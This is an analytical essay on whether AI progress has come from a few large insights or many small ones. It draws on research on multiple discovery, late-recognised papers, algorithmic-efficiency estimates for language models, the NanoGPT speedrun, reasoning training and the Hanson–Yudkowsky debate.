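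The torpedo bat is thickest near the spot where a batter usually hits the ball. It became famous in March 2025, when the New York Yankees hit nine home runs in one game, some of them with the new bats. Baseball clubs spend heavily on small advantages, so many people had a reason to look for a better bat. It's unclear how much they had missed, because the effect of the new shape is hard to measure and may be small.

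Bitcoin is a better example. Since the 1990s, people on cryptography mailing lists had been trying to create digital money that worked without a bank. Satoshi Nakamoto published a nine-page solution in 2008. Its main ingredients, such as chained timestamps and puzzles that take computing power to solve, had all existed since about 1997, so the combination went unnoticed for some eleven years. The search was small, though, and had little funding.

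Pearl's work on causation also mostly qualifies. Scientists in many fields want to know when they can infer a cause from data without doing an experiment. The geneticist Sewall Wright was drawing diagrams with arrows for causes by 1921, but Pearl didn't publish a simple rule for using such a diagram to tell which other factors a study must adjust for until the 1990s. In between, many statisticians thought causation was outside their subject, so fewer of them looked for such a rule than the question's importance would suggest.

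Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, only a year after the discovery of the neutron. However, physicists overlooked nuclear fission, which makes a chain reaction in uranium possible. In 1934 Enrico Fermi's team in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons and believed they had made heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested in print that year that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces. Several of the world's best laboratories worked on the puzzle, but nobody recognised fission until Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in their samples in late 1938. Other laboratories confirmed it within weeks.

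So able people can miss a short idea for years while looking for it, but five hand-picked examples can't show how often this happens.

### Ideas that several people find at once

We can measure how thorough a search has been by how often the searchers find the same things. Suppose two proofreaders each find 20 errors in a book. If 16 of the errors are the same, each reader caught about 80% of what the other caught, so the book probably has about 25 errors and they both missed only one. If just two are the same, each caught about 10% of what the other caught, so the book probably has about 200 errors and they both missed about 162.

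Scientists have often made the same discovery independently, as Newton and Leibniz famously did with calculus. The sociologist Robert Merton collected 264 cases, and the psychologist Dean Simonton later collected 1,434. Merton observed that scholars had discovered multiple discovery itself many times, according to an essay by Brian Potter in (Roughly) Daily (2025). Merton concluded that a discovery made by only one person is the exception that needs explaining, a view that *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) calls "Merton's Hypothesis". In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, the legal scholar Lemley cites surveys that found two or more teams invented almost every significant technology at about the same time. The exceptions often came from accidents or failed experiments.

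But a collection of duplicates doesn't show what share of all ideas they make up. The economist Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviews studies that estimate this share:

- In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists, 1.2% said that someone had already beaten them to their current project. If they were halfway through on average, about 2.5% of projects end this way.
- Biologists who work out the shape of a protein deposit their result in a confidential database before they publish, so researchers can see who was working on the same thing. More than one team had independently solved 2.9% of the proteins.
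- Between 1998 and 2014, the US patent office ruled on 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first. That is about 0.02% of the patents from a comparable period.

Clancy then asks what would happen if the discoverer of a typical idea had given up. If there is a 2–3% chance each year that someone else publishes it, the chance of that happening within 20 years is only 33–46%.

Important ideas attract more people. The most popular group of proteins in the database had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. If an important idea has a 10% chance of being rediscovered each year, as Clancy assumes for illustration, the chance of rediscovery within 20 years rises to 88%. He thinks the ideas most at risk of being missed are those that only later prove important, because few people work on them.

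It's hard to say which group an insight into intelligence belongs to. Everyone knows AGI would be valuable, just as biologists know which proteins matter for medicine. But a biologist who picks a protein already knows what to work on, while an AI researcher has to choose among thousands of possible ideas, and the right one may look no more promising than the rest. The transformer, for example, was designed to improve translation. Clancy's 10% therefore fits a missing insight best when researchers can see in advance what problem it would solve.

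Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tried to settle Merton's question with far more data. They took 12,564 influential papers that had largely replaced the earlier work they relied on most, meaning that later papers cited the new work and not the old. They counted two papers as versions of the same discovery if both had replaced the same work. They found that breakthroughs tend to come in groups, and concluded that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right conditions.

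This method counts papers with the same target, even though they may not have reached it independently. One example is the structure of DNA. James Watson and Francis Crick, and also Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling, replaced an incorrect model by Linus Pauling and Robert Corey, but Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's data.

The same study found that a few discoveries had very many finders, which contradicts Merton's assumption that chance alone decides how many people find each one. This makes duplicates weaker evidence of a thorough search. If some errors in a book are glaring, two proofreaders will both find them, and their lists will overlap heavily even if both people missed dozens of subtle errors.

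The Cold War kept Soviet and American mathematicians largely apart for decades, which makes it a rough experiment. Clancy quotes the mathematician Persi Diaconis, who had spent 20 years asking every American who might be able to help with a certain problem. When contact resumed, he learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems. A large, able community had apparently missed ideas that another one already had. But the many Soviet results that arrived don't seem to have transformed American mathematics, perhaps because the most important ones had already reached Americans or Americans had found them too.

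### Papers that nobody noticed for decades

People can also publish an idea without anyone else seeing its importance. Citation researchers call papers that become popular only after many years "sleeping beauties". In *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) looked for them among 22 million papers spanning more than a century. They drew a straight line from each paper's citations in its first year to those in its best year. For every year in between, they measured how far citations fell below the line, divided the gap by that year's citations (or by one if there were none), and added up the results. A paper whose citations rise steadily scores zero, while one with no citations until 50 years after publication, when it gets 100, scores 2,450.

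Scores for late recognition ran smoothly from ordinary papers to extreme ones, which suggests that late recognition is not a rare anomaly. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on fitting lines and planes to data began to draw heavy citation in 2002. A 1958 method for making graphite oxide did so in 2007, after physicists had learned to isolate graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The late attention often came from other fields, which supplied at least three-quarters of the citations for about 80% of the thousand highest-scoring papers.

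However, citation counts exaggerate the neglect. Pearson's method became a standard tool long before 2002, and many people used it without citing him. Thirteen of the 15 highest-scoring papers began to be cited often between 1994 and 2007, and most of the 15 are about surfaces, thin films or tiny particles. The growth of nanotechnology probably explains much of this, because it gave old results a new use.

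Others describe long delays as unusual. *"Smart Girls" versus "Sleeping Beauties" in the Sciences* (2016) calls late recognition "a more or less rare phenomenon". Van Raan's *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) reports that the longer a paper goes almost uncited, the less likely it is to become widely cited. That could be because most such papers have little value, or because people no longer read them.

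Sometimes people find a simple idea again and again while the earlier papers go unread. *Re-inventing Willis* traces the branching process, a model of how a family line spreads or dies out, to work from the 1840s and lists six rediscoveries between 1873 and 1947. In such cases, an idea that was likely to be found was still unlikely to spread between fields. An insight into learning could likewise already be in a neuroscience or statistics journal that few AI researchers read.

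### Neural networks before 2012

Neural networks are the best-known late success in AI. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized backpropagation in 1986, and by 1989 Yann LeCun's team had used it to train a network to read handwritten postcodes. Yet most computer-vision researchers took up neural networks only after AlexNet, a network built by Hinton and two students, won a photo-labelling contest in 2012. Its error rate was about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up.

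Slow hardware accounts for most of the 26 years that people seem to have overlooked a simple idea. Training AlexNet took about $5\times10^{17}$ calculations. A 1989 workstation doing a million calculations a second would have needed around 16,000 years, and a good home computer from the mid-2000s more than a year and a half. AlexNet trained in under a week on two graphics cards made for video games.

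AlexNet also needed data. It learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs from ImageNet, a collection released in 2009, while LeCun's postcode network had learned from about 7,300 images. Programmers had been able to write general-purpose software for graphics cards fairly easily only since 2007. So everything AlexNet needed had existed for about three years when it won the ImageNet competition in 2012.

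Fashion also played a part. In the 1990s and 2000s, many researchers preferred methods with cleaner mathematics, which often did as well as neural networks on the small datasets of the time. That preference was reasonable given what they could test, but it left fewer people ready to try large networks when the hardware arrived.

One ingredient of AlexNet does seem to have been overlooked. Each unit in a network applies a simple function to its input and passes on the result, and researchers usually chose a function with an S-shaped curve. Backpropagation multiplies the slopes of these curves, layer by layer. The slope of the most common curve is never more than a quarter, so over ten layers the slopes can shrink the learning signal to about a millionth of its size. Sepp Hochreiter described this general problem in 1991. AlexNet's function partly solves it by replacing negative inputs with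 zero and leaving positive ones unchanged, which keeps the slope at one for every positive input.

Kunihiko Fukushima had used this function in 1969, but it became popular only around 2010. AlexNet's builders reported that it made a smaller test network learn six times faster. The function fits in one line of code, it was valuable, and many people were trying to train deep networks. Researchers in the 1990s could have tested it on small networks with the computers they had. It is a better example for Byrnes than suitcases or baseball bats, and it suggests that AI researchers can miss a useful trick for about 20 years. But it was only one of several changes that made deep networks practical, so the gap is better evidence about useful tricks than about anything as large as a core of intelligence.

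### Old ideas in new proofs

Byrnes's other example is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how regularly prime numbers are spread out. It carries a million-dollar prize, and generations of mathematicians have worked on it. Byrnes suggested in 2025 that the proof might not be very complicated, because many proofs look elegant in hindsight.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude, written in about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop".

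That is not elegant, but the first proof of a theorem is seldom the shortest, and this one also covers a more general conjecture. The central idea may be much shorter than the proof. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge says he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late on. If people can't shorten the rest, the proof will show that a short idea can take an enormous amount of work to carry out. So far, the proof doesn't show that mathematicians had overlooked anything simple.

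The quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis that OpenAI's AI proved in October, is better evidence of an oversight. Mathematicians had long expected a proof to need new concepts, but this one connected existing ones, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Alexander Dunn, a number theorist, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Dunn had helped to develop some of the techniques it used, so they can't all have been available for long.

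Claude's 3SUM algorithm shows how researchers can convince themselves not to look for a faster method. One of the problems behind it is to determine, for each link in a sparse network, whether that link is one side of a triangle. Researchers had shown that a fast method for a problem of this kind would also give fast methods for 3SUM and for all-pairs shortest paths, the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network. Nobody had fast methods for those, so experts concluded that the triangle problem was hard. MIT taught it as a hard problem in the lecture *All Edge Sparse Triangles, Exact Triangle* (2024), two years before the discovery.

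The reasoning was sound as long as the other problems really were hard. But Alman and Vassilevska Williams used the same links to turn a fast method for triangles into faster methods for those problems, lowering the exponent for shortest paths from 3 to 2.9995. Much of the solution already existed, because researchers had worked out the links while gathering evidence that no faster methods were possible.

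Experts misjudged the next step as well. Alman and Vassilevska Williams could not extend their method to sums of four or more numbers, and they offered a technical reason why such problems had resisted progress. About six weeks later, Chan and colleagues beat the supposed limit for every odd count of numbers from five up. They called this "an unintended byproduct" of simplifying the original algorithm. Their short 3SUM solution used a set-merging method from 2010, so the solution had gone unnoticed for up to 16 years.

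AI may also have produced a new case of simultaneous discovery. In 2026 OpenAI resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a prize question about the equations of fluid flow. Willison reports in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Alpöge had been working on related problems with AI for almost a year and had a breakthrough on 15 August. Rumours then spread and a dispute followed, so the two results may not be independent.

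### What the lists leave out

A list of late discoveries leaves out the ideas that people found promptly. Suppose a field has 100 simple insights. People find 80 of them within two years of when they first could, find another 15 after 20 years, and still haven't found the other five. A list of late discoveries contains only the 15 and makes a 20-year delay look normal, although the average delay for the 95 found is about five years. A list of simultaneous discoveries probably draws mostly on the 80 and makes the search look thorough. Neither list includes the five undiscovered insights, which are the ones that matter for whether the big, simple ideas about intelligence have already been found.

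The mathematical results have a similar bias. By 2026, the famous open problems were the ones people had failed to solve, so any short solution AI found to one of them was bound to be one that people had missed. OpenAI announced 377 results at once in October, but calculating a success rate would also require the number of problems its models tried.

A list of problems drawn up in advance would be fairer. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects more than a thousand problems posed by Paul Erdős, and anyone can check what share of them AI has solved. That share could still mislead, because many of the problems had received little attention, and Bloom marks a problem as open when he doesn't know of a solution. In October 2025, researchers at OpenAI used GPT-5 to find published solutions to ten problems that the site still listed as open. People had already solved these problems,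 but the solutions had been overlooked.

Recent ideas also can't have gone unnoticed for long. For example, a method that needs the computing power of 2022 can't yet have gone unnoticed for 20 years. The table shows the chance that someone will have found an idea after a given number of years, if the chance of finding it is the same every year.

| Chance of discovery per year | After 4 years | After 20 years | After 40 years |
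|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 33% | 55% |
| 3% | 11% | 46% | 70% |
| 10% | 34% | 88% | 99% |

Researchers would have had at least a moderate chance, and maybe a very high one, of finding a simple idea by now if they could have tested it on the computers of 1986. The chance could easily be below a third for an idea that needs the largest training runs of the past few years. The real yearly chance of discovery has probably risen as AI research has grown.

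This is a problem for Byrnes, who estimated that training a system with the missing algorithm would take about $2\times10^{22}$ calculations. A thousand graphics cards like the two that trained AlexNet could have done that in about five months at full speed, so a rich laboratory could have trained such a system since about 2012. If the chance of someone finding the algorithm were 3% a year, the chance of finding it within those 14 years would be about 35%. At 10% a year, it would be about 77%. The less computing power his algorithm needs, the longer people have had to find it, and the more their failure counts against it.

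## Whether AI has advanced by a few large steps or many small ones

If most of AI's progress came from a few large steps, another large step would be less surprising than if the progress came from thousands of small improvements. Language models are a good place to check, because researchers can still train the old designs and compare them with new ones. They usually measure an idea by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method needs to match the new one. If the old method takes thirty days to reach an accuracy that the new one reaches in ten days on the same machine, the gain is threefold.

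### The 22,000-fold estimate

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024) collected more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months. Later work puts the total gain over the period at 22,000-fold, although eleven full years at that rate would give about 90,000-fold.

The estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% interval for the halving time of two to 22 months. With a halving time of 22 months, eleven years of progress would amount to only a 64-fold improvement. Ho has since written for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, that his model assumed that software improves smoothly over time and is equally good in every laboratory. Parker Whitfill argued that the second assumption could badly bias the estimate, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine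 times slower.

Even an exact figure for the total gain wouldn't show whether it came from a few large steps or many small ones. A 22,000-fold gain could come from 105 improvements of 10% each or from two of about 150-fold each.

### Putting the old parts back

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out whether AI has advanced by a few large steps or many small ones. They took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older equivalent, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error. It needed 44% more with an older way of marking each word's position, 67% more with an older version of gradient descent, and 87% more after they moved the step that keeps the network's numbers in a steady range back to its original place. Changing the schedule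 for shrinking the learning steps made a difference of less than 5%.

Forecasters usually multiply such gains together. The full set of changes includes the switch to transformers from long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), the leading design for language before 2017, which read a text one word at a time and keep a running summary. Multiplying the gains from all these changes gives a predicted 21.7-fold gain, but when Gundlach and colleagues compared the modern transformer directly with an LSTM, they found only a 7.9-fold gain.

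They explain the shortfall by analogy with a Model T engine, which might run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T. The parts of a modern network suit one another, so removing one hurts performance more than introducing it originally helped. The size of the shortfall is uncertain, though. For four components that developers changed after 2017, multiplying the separate gains predicts a 3.55-fold improvement, while the direct comparison gives either 1.33-fold or 2.7-fold, depending on how one reads the training curves. Still, combining the gains from separate tests of many small insights will probably give too large a total.

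Gundlach and colleagues then added published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs, which run only part of the network for each token. These brought the total to about 76-fold and left a factor of 290 to explain.

### An advantage that grows with compute

The missing factor might come from scale-dependent innovations, whose advantage grows as developers use more compute. To look for them, the team trained LSTMs and transformers in a range of sizes, up to about 20 million and 29 million parameters. For each design, the error $L$ fell with compute $C$ roughly as

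$$L - 1.9 = A\,C^{-\alpha},$$

where 1.9 is the error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent $\alpha$ was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. To match a transformer trained with compute $C$, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to $C^{0.093/0.067}$, or about $C^{1.39}$. The transformer's advantage grows as $C^{0.39}$, so it multiplies by about 2.4 each time compute rises tenfold.

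The figures in the first version of the paper differ somewhat from those in the revision of November 2026:

| Calculations used to train the transformer | Advantage over an LSTM, first version | Advantage, latest version |
|---|---|---|
| About $10^{15}$ | 6-fold | 7.9-fold |
| Between $10^{16}$ and $10^{17}$ | 28-fold | 29-fold |
| Typical scale in 2017 (extrapolated) | 91-fold | 77-fold |

The team also examined a change in how developers divide compute between making a model bigger and training it on more text. Under rules that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, a developer with ten times as much compute would make the model 5.4 times as big but use only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 DeepMind researchers found that both should grow by about the same factor, roughly 3.2, and trained a model called Chinchilla to test this. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that this correction saved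 almost no compute at $10^{20}$ calculations but cut the necessary compute by a factor of 3.7 at $1.3\times10^{22}$, their figure for 2023.

At that scale, they credit the switch from LSTMs to early transformers with a 352-fold gain. The Chinchilla correction and a factor of 2.6 for everything else bring the total to 3,360-fold. Because gains multiply, they compare the logarithms, so a hundredfold gain counts as two tenfold ones. Measured this way, the transformer accounts for 72% of the total, and the transformer and the Chinchilla correction together account for 88%.

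When Gundlach and colleagues presented the work at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2026, they estimated the total at 6,930-fold, about twice the latest figure. Scale-dependent changes accounted for close to 90% of the total in both versions. That share would fall to 72% if the full 22,000-fold estimate were right and small improvements had supplied all the rest.

It's less clear that these were two big insights. The Chinchilla change corrected a mistake that came partly from experiments on models that were too small. The transformer combined attention with other ideas published in the previous few years, such as connections that skip layers. Gundlach and colleagues swapped the whole design at once, so we can't tell from their result how much each idea contributed. The transformer can be counted as one huge step or as several moderate ones that happened to work very well together.

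### Why a big insight can look minor at first

If we extend the two curves backwards, they meet at about $10^{13}$ calculations. With fewer calculations than that, the LSTM would have done better. A 1989 workstation doing a million calculations a second would have needed nearly four months to reach that point. This is a rough extrapolation, but it suggests that someone who invented the transformer decades early could have tested it properly and given up on it.

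Small tests can also make an idea look better than it is. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that look good at small scale and then disappoint at large scale. A laboratory therefore has to choose which promising ideas deserve an expensive test, and it will often pass over one with an advantage of a few per cent.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* suggests that ideas like the transformer won't stay hidden forever, because finding them takes less judgement as compute grows. If nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one might now be a hundred times better than an LSTM, while a good one would be a thousand times better. Researchers could hardly miss a hundredfold improvement.

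This makes a sudden jump less likely. If people find a scale-dependent insight as soon as its advantage becomes noticeable, the insight will first appear as a modest improvement and become important over the following years. A jump would require everyone to dismiss the idea in small tests and someone to then try it at a scale where its advantage was already enormous.

One big step can also produce a smooth trend. Suppose developers switched to transformers in 2018 and then improved nothing except the size of their computers. Byrnes points out in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that the usual method would still show algorithmic progress every year, because the transformer's lead over the LSTM would keep growing. In a similar case from Gundlach and colleagues, a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers gains 63% in efficiency each year when measured against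 LSTMs, but has a constant twofold advantage over ordinary transformers.

A steady curve of algorithmic progress is poor evidence that there were many small insights, since one insight and a growing budget for computers could produce the same curve.

### How far to trust the result

The training runs in these experiments used at most about $10^{18}$ calculations, while the headline figures are for runs ten thousand times larger. Epoch AI describes this as "heroically extrapolating". A small mistake in the exponents makes a large difference over such a distance. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, holding the error at $10^{16}$ calculations fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction accounted for most of the gain across that range.

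The comparison may also have been unfair to LSTMs. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers well, and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. But the transformer's estimated lead at 2017 scale is roughly in line with other estimates. Ho and colleagues put it at 60-fold, and another study put it at 20- to 50-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues credited mixture-of-experts designs with a constant twofold gain, but the true gain may be larger. Forethought cites one study that found a sevenfold gain at $10^{22}$ calculations and another that found a 20-fold gain at $10^{20}$, with the advantage still growing in both. If either study is right, mixture-of-experts was a third large step.

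The most serious omission is data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han trained models on different combinations of published model designs and public collections of training text, using one of each from several years between 2019 and 2025. With $10^{19}$ calculations, the newest text gave a 12-fold gain over the oldest, and the newest design gave a 3.7-fold gain. Together they gave about a 15-fold gain, less than the 44-fold gain expected if the two effects multiplied. Patel and Han warn that small models like theirs probably benefit most from carefully chosen text, and that newer designs were valuable mainly because they made much larger training runs possible.

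Millidge had argued for the importance of data earlier, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). If he is right, recent progress looks more like Hanson's city, where success depends on getting many details right, because choosing good text requires many separate decisions. But some of the gain may come from simpler causes. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026), Gundlach suggests that OpenAI could have trained GPT-2 much more efficiently by using more text of the same quality and repeating it less.

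Byrnes tried to check the overall picture against one case, the cost of training GPT-2. OpenAI spent about \$43,000 training it in 2019, and seven years later a programmer could match it on a set of tests for \$73. Byrnes guesses this 600-fold saving came from cheaper hardware (6-fold), better data (8-fold), better learning algorithms (5-fold) and better use of the chips (2.5-fold). He thinks improvements to the core learning algorithm since the transformer total less than tenfold.

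Dario Amodei gave a different account in 2025. He wrote that leading companies often find improvements of about 1.2-fold, sometimes of twofold, and very occasionally of tenfold, and he guessed that the total was about fourfold a year. One tenfold improvement has the same effect as about 13 of the 1.2-fold ones, so we can't tell which kind matters more without knowing how often each occurs. Byrnes suspects that the total counts some hardware twice. If a company buys more chips and its engineers then find ways to keep them all as busy as before, they may record that work as algorithmic progress, although from outside it looks like more compute. But companies don't publish their best methods, so Amodei may know about improvements that Byrnes doesn't.

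### Seventy-seven records

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of error as quickly as possible on eight high-end chips. Its results are an unusually complete record of small improvements. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Together, these records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. On average, each record was less than 5% faster than the one before.

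METR sorted the records by how hard their underlying ideas were to see. Shallow and moderate ideas, such as changing a setting or adopting a new software library, produced a 21-fold gain, which leaves only about 1.5-fold for deep ideas and breakthroughs. METR's example of a breakthrough is Muon, a new rule for adjusting a network's parameters, which developers later used to train large Chinese models. According to the record table in *modded-nanogpt*, Muon cut the training time from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. The previous record had cut more, from 45 minutes to 31.4, by tuning the learning rate and changing how the model marks word positions.

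On a logarithmic scale, shallow and moderate ideas account for 89% of the speedrun's gain, almost exactly the share that Gundlach and colleagues attributed to two large changes. The results are compatible because the contest began with a transformer, so contestants could not repeat the largest step, the switch to that design. The contest also holds the data and the approximate size of the model fixed, so an idea that helps only at a much greater scale would not win.

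Gundlach found that most records in the medium-sized version of the speedrun brought modest gains, and took this as support for the view that a few great algorithms matter most. A follower of Hanson could reasonably cite the same distribution for the opposite view, because the speedrun's records added up to a 31-fold gain in under two years, from a starting program that was already well optimised. Gundlach also reports that his team's experiments imply a 2.85-fold gain between 2019 and 2023, while the speedrun's rate implies 6.77-fold. He attributes some of the difference to tricks that suit only the speedrun, but thinks his team probably missed some innovations too.

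The speedrun also fits poorly with Byrnes's idea that people quickly get close to the best that a method can do. He takes the history of LLMs as modest support for this idea, which is one reason he expects a new kind of AI to improve very fast once it works. Progress in the speedrun slowed after the first 15-fold gain, and a commenter on *How the NanoGPT speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* recalled thinking that progress was over. Contestants then more than halved the time again. For METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026), two prolific contributors gave answers that imply about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain, or around 1,100 hours to halve the time. METR was surprised to find no clear sign that the hours needed for each 1% gain had risen since January 2025.

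AI systems have also started to find these small gains. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes AI agents that carried out about 10,000 training runs in two weeks and beat the human record in one version of the contest by 2%. Another agent found that the program had been ignoring one of its settings, a mistake people had overlooked for months.

### Whether reasoning training counts

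The best recent candidate for a big, simple insight is using reinforcement learning, the learning from reward described earlier, to train models to reason. A model writes out its reasoning on a mathematics or programming problem, a computer checks the final answer, and training makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. OpenAI released its first model of this kind, o1, in September 2024.

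The idea behind reasoning models can be stated in one sentence, and it improved performance a lot. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models improved on science and mathematics tests about as much as they would have with ten times more compute in their original training. Forethought thinks the method has probably produced the largest single improvement in AI performance of the last few years.

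Some of that gain comes from the far greater amount of calculation a reasoning model does for each answer, which doesn't count as insight under the definition used here. But training a model to use the extra calculation well does count, and because it changed how every leading laboratory works, it probably qualifies as a big insight.

It is harder to say whether reasoning training was new. It applies learning from reward to a model already trained on next-token prediction, and both were on the list of known insights. Millidge adds that the advance came partly from data. Training can reinforce success only if the model sometimes succeeds, and by then models had learned enough from text to do so. The method can work with a model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, but hardly at all with one that needs a billion. This also suggests that the method depends on scale. Forethought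 thinks this is likely but knows of no experiment that has measured it cleanly.

Studies that measure only efficiency will tend to undercount insights that make something possible for the first time, and may miss them altogether. The usual measure, compute-equivalent gain, is how much more compute the old method would need to match the new one. If the old method levels off before it gets there, no amount is enough. Byrnes therefore leaves reasoning training out of his efficiency figures, although he considers it important.

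Reasoning training didn't give its discoverer, OpenAI, a long lead. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek published a model comparable to OpenAI's o1 in January 2025, four months after o1 came out. A big, simple insight can evidently arrive without putting one team far ahead of the rest.

### Who won the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

Several readers have gone back to the 2008–2013 debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson to see whose expectations fit what happened. In 2023, one of them judged each prediction by whose followers would have been more surprised by events. Yudkowsky got a point on Cyc, the hand-built store of facts, and another for expecting AI to arrive before computer copies of scanned human brains. Hanson got points for expecting AI designs to become more alike and improvements to spread easily between them, and another on the importance of hardware. This reader concluded that Hanson had done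 slightly better, while another thought Yudkowsky came off better despite some major mistakes.

The evidence on hardware clearly favors Hanson. Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even one from 1996, could run a mind about as capable as a person's. Hanson thought that AI succeeded when hardware became cheap enough to apply old methods on a larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute behind notable models grew 4.1-fold a year, or about five million-fold over eleven years. That is far more than even the 22,000-fold estimate for algorithms, and Ho and colleagues also concluded that compute had contributed more than algorithms.

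A commenter defended Yudkowsky by arguing that people in 2008 might have worked out transformers for themselves if given modern AI chips, but might have got a long way on their own hardware if given the transformer paper. The scaling results count against the claim about the paper. A week of training on the best graphics card of 2008 would have given a transformer less than a hundredfold advantage over an LSTM, whereas a modern AI chip does about a thousand times as many calculations per second as that card.

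Readers disagree most about whether progress came from a few insights or many. The reader who scored the debate awarded this point to Hanson, citing a remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 through hundreds of small changes. A critic replied that the transformer's central idea was very simple and that GPT-4 was mostly GPT-3 with far more compute and the engineering needed to use it.

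Both descriptions can be accurate, because "a few insights" can mean several things. Gundlach and colleagues' results favour Yudkowsky if it means that a few ideas account for most of the gain in efficiency, or that the finished design is simple. Hanson was closer if it means that a small team could build the system once it had the ideas, since the leading models have needed huge amounts of hardware and the work of many people. He also looks right if it means that inventors could tell in advance how much an idea would matter, because the transformer began as a better way to translate.

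The critic went further and bet that within two or three years someone would match GPT-4 with very simple code and no more than two new insights beyond GPT-3. Such a bet is hard to settle, as DeepSeek-V3 shows. Released in December 2024, it was about as capable as GPT-4. Ho thinks its algorithm doesn't look very different from GPT-2's, but it uses mixture of experts, a different form of attention and a different way of marking word positions, and its makers did a great deal of engineering to train it cheaply.

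## How to estimate the rate of field-changing discoveries

If a few ideas such as the transformer account for most of AI's progress, forecasters need to know how often such ideas come along. Researchers have tried to estimate this by counting past insights, reasoning from how long AI has gone without success, looking at comparable cases, and measuring how much progress each researcher makes. Their results are hard to compare because some are about when AGI will arrive, and others about how soon people solve a particular problem or how often a technology jumps ahead of its trend.

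### Counting past insights

The Median Group, a small research organisation, made the kind of count that the LessWrong commenters had wanted to plot. It listed AI discoveries that it judged at least as significant as LSTMs, not counting faster computers, and fitted a straight line to their running total from 1945 onwards.

The line shows how quickly insights arrive but not how many AGI needs. For that, users of the group's interactive model can enter their own guess about the fraction found so far, or use a Pareto distribution, a curve that leaves a lot of room for very large numbers. Let $R$ be the number of insights AGI needs, divided by the number people have found. The Pareto distribution gives the chance that $R$ is greater than some number $r$ as

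$$P(R > r) = r^{-a}.$$

If the total rises in a straight line from zero in 1945, then in 2050, after 105 years, it will be 105/77 times its 2022 value, reached after 77 years. The chance that this is enough is $1 - (77/105)^a$.

In a review of forecasts from around 2022, Epoch AI read the model as giving an 8% chance of transformative AI (AI that changes the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did) by 2050, a 10% chance by 2060, and even odds only after the year 3000. Setting $a$ to about a quarter roughly reproduces these figures and implies an even chance that AGI needs more than 16 times as many insights as people had found by 2022. Setting $a$ to 1 lowers the median to twice as many and raises the chance by 2050 to 27%. We can't determine the right value of $a$ from a list of past discoveries.

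The forecast doesn't depend on how many insights are on the list. A list of 50 gives the same forecast as a list of 500 if both grow at a constant rate from the same year. The historical work therefore contributes only the claim that the rate is constant, which is doubtful. Epoch AI points out that this assumption could be too optimistic if people found the easy insights first, or too pessimistic if a growing field finds them faster. Its staff gave the model a weight of only 0.03, out of a total of 1 across five models.

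Someone also has to judge which discoveries are as significant as the LSTM, and that judgment changes over time. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the LSTM in 1997, but it became a standard tool only in the 2010s, and transformers then replaced it for most work with language. A judge in 2000 might have left it out, one in 2015 would have ranked it near the top, and one today might consider it an intermediate step. A simple count also treats the LSTM and the transformer as equal, although Gundlach and colleagues attributed 72% of the efficiency gain they measured to the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

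Late recognition can make a steady rate of discovery look like a decline. Suppose a field produces 20 important insights every decade, and people take ten years on average to recognise one, with the same chance of recognition each year. A list made today would include about 15 from the decade before last but only seven from the last decade. A fairer comparison would use lists made equally soon after the insights they cover. For example, we could compare what people in 1996 thought were the main insights of the previous ten years with what people now think are the main insights of the last ten.

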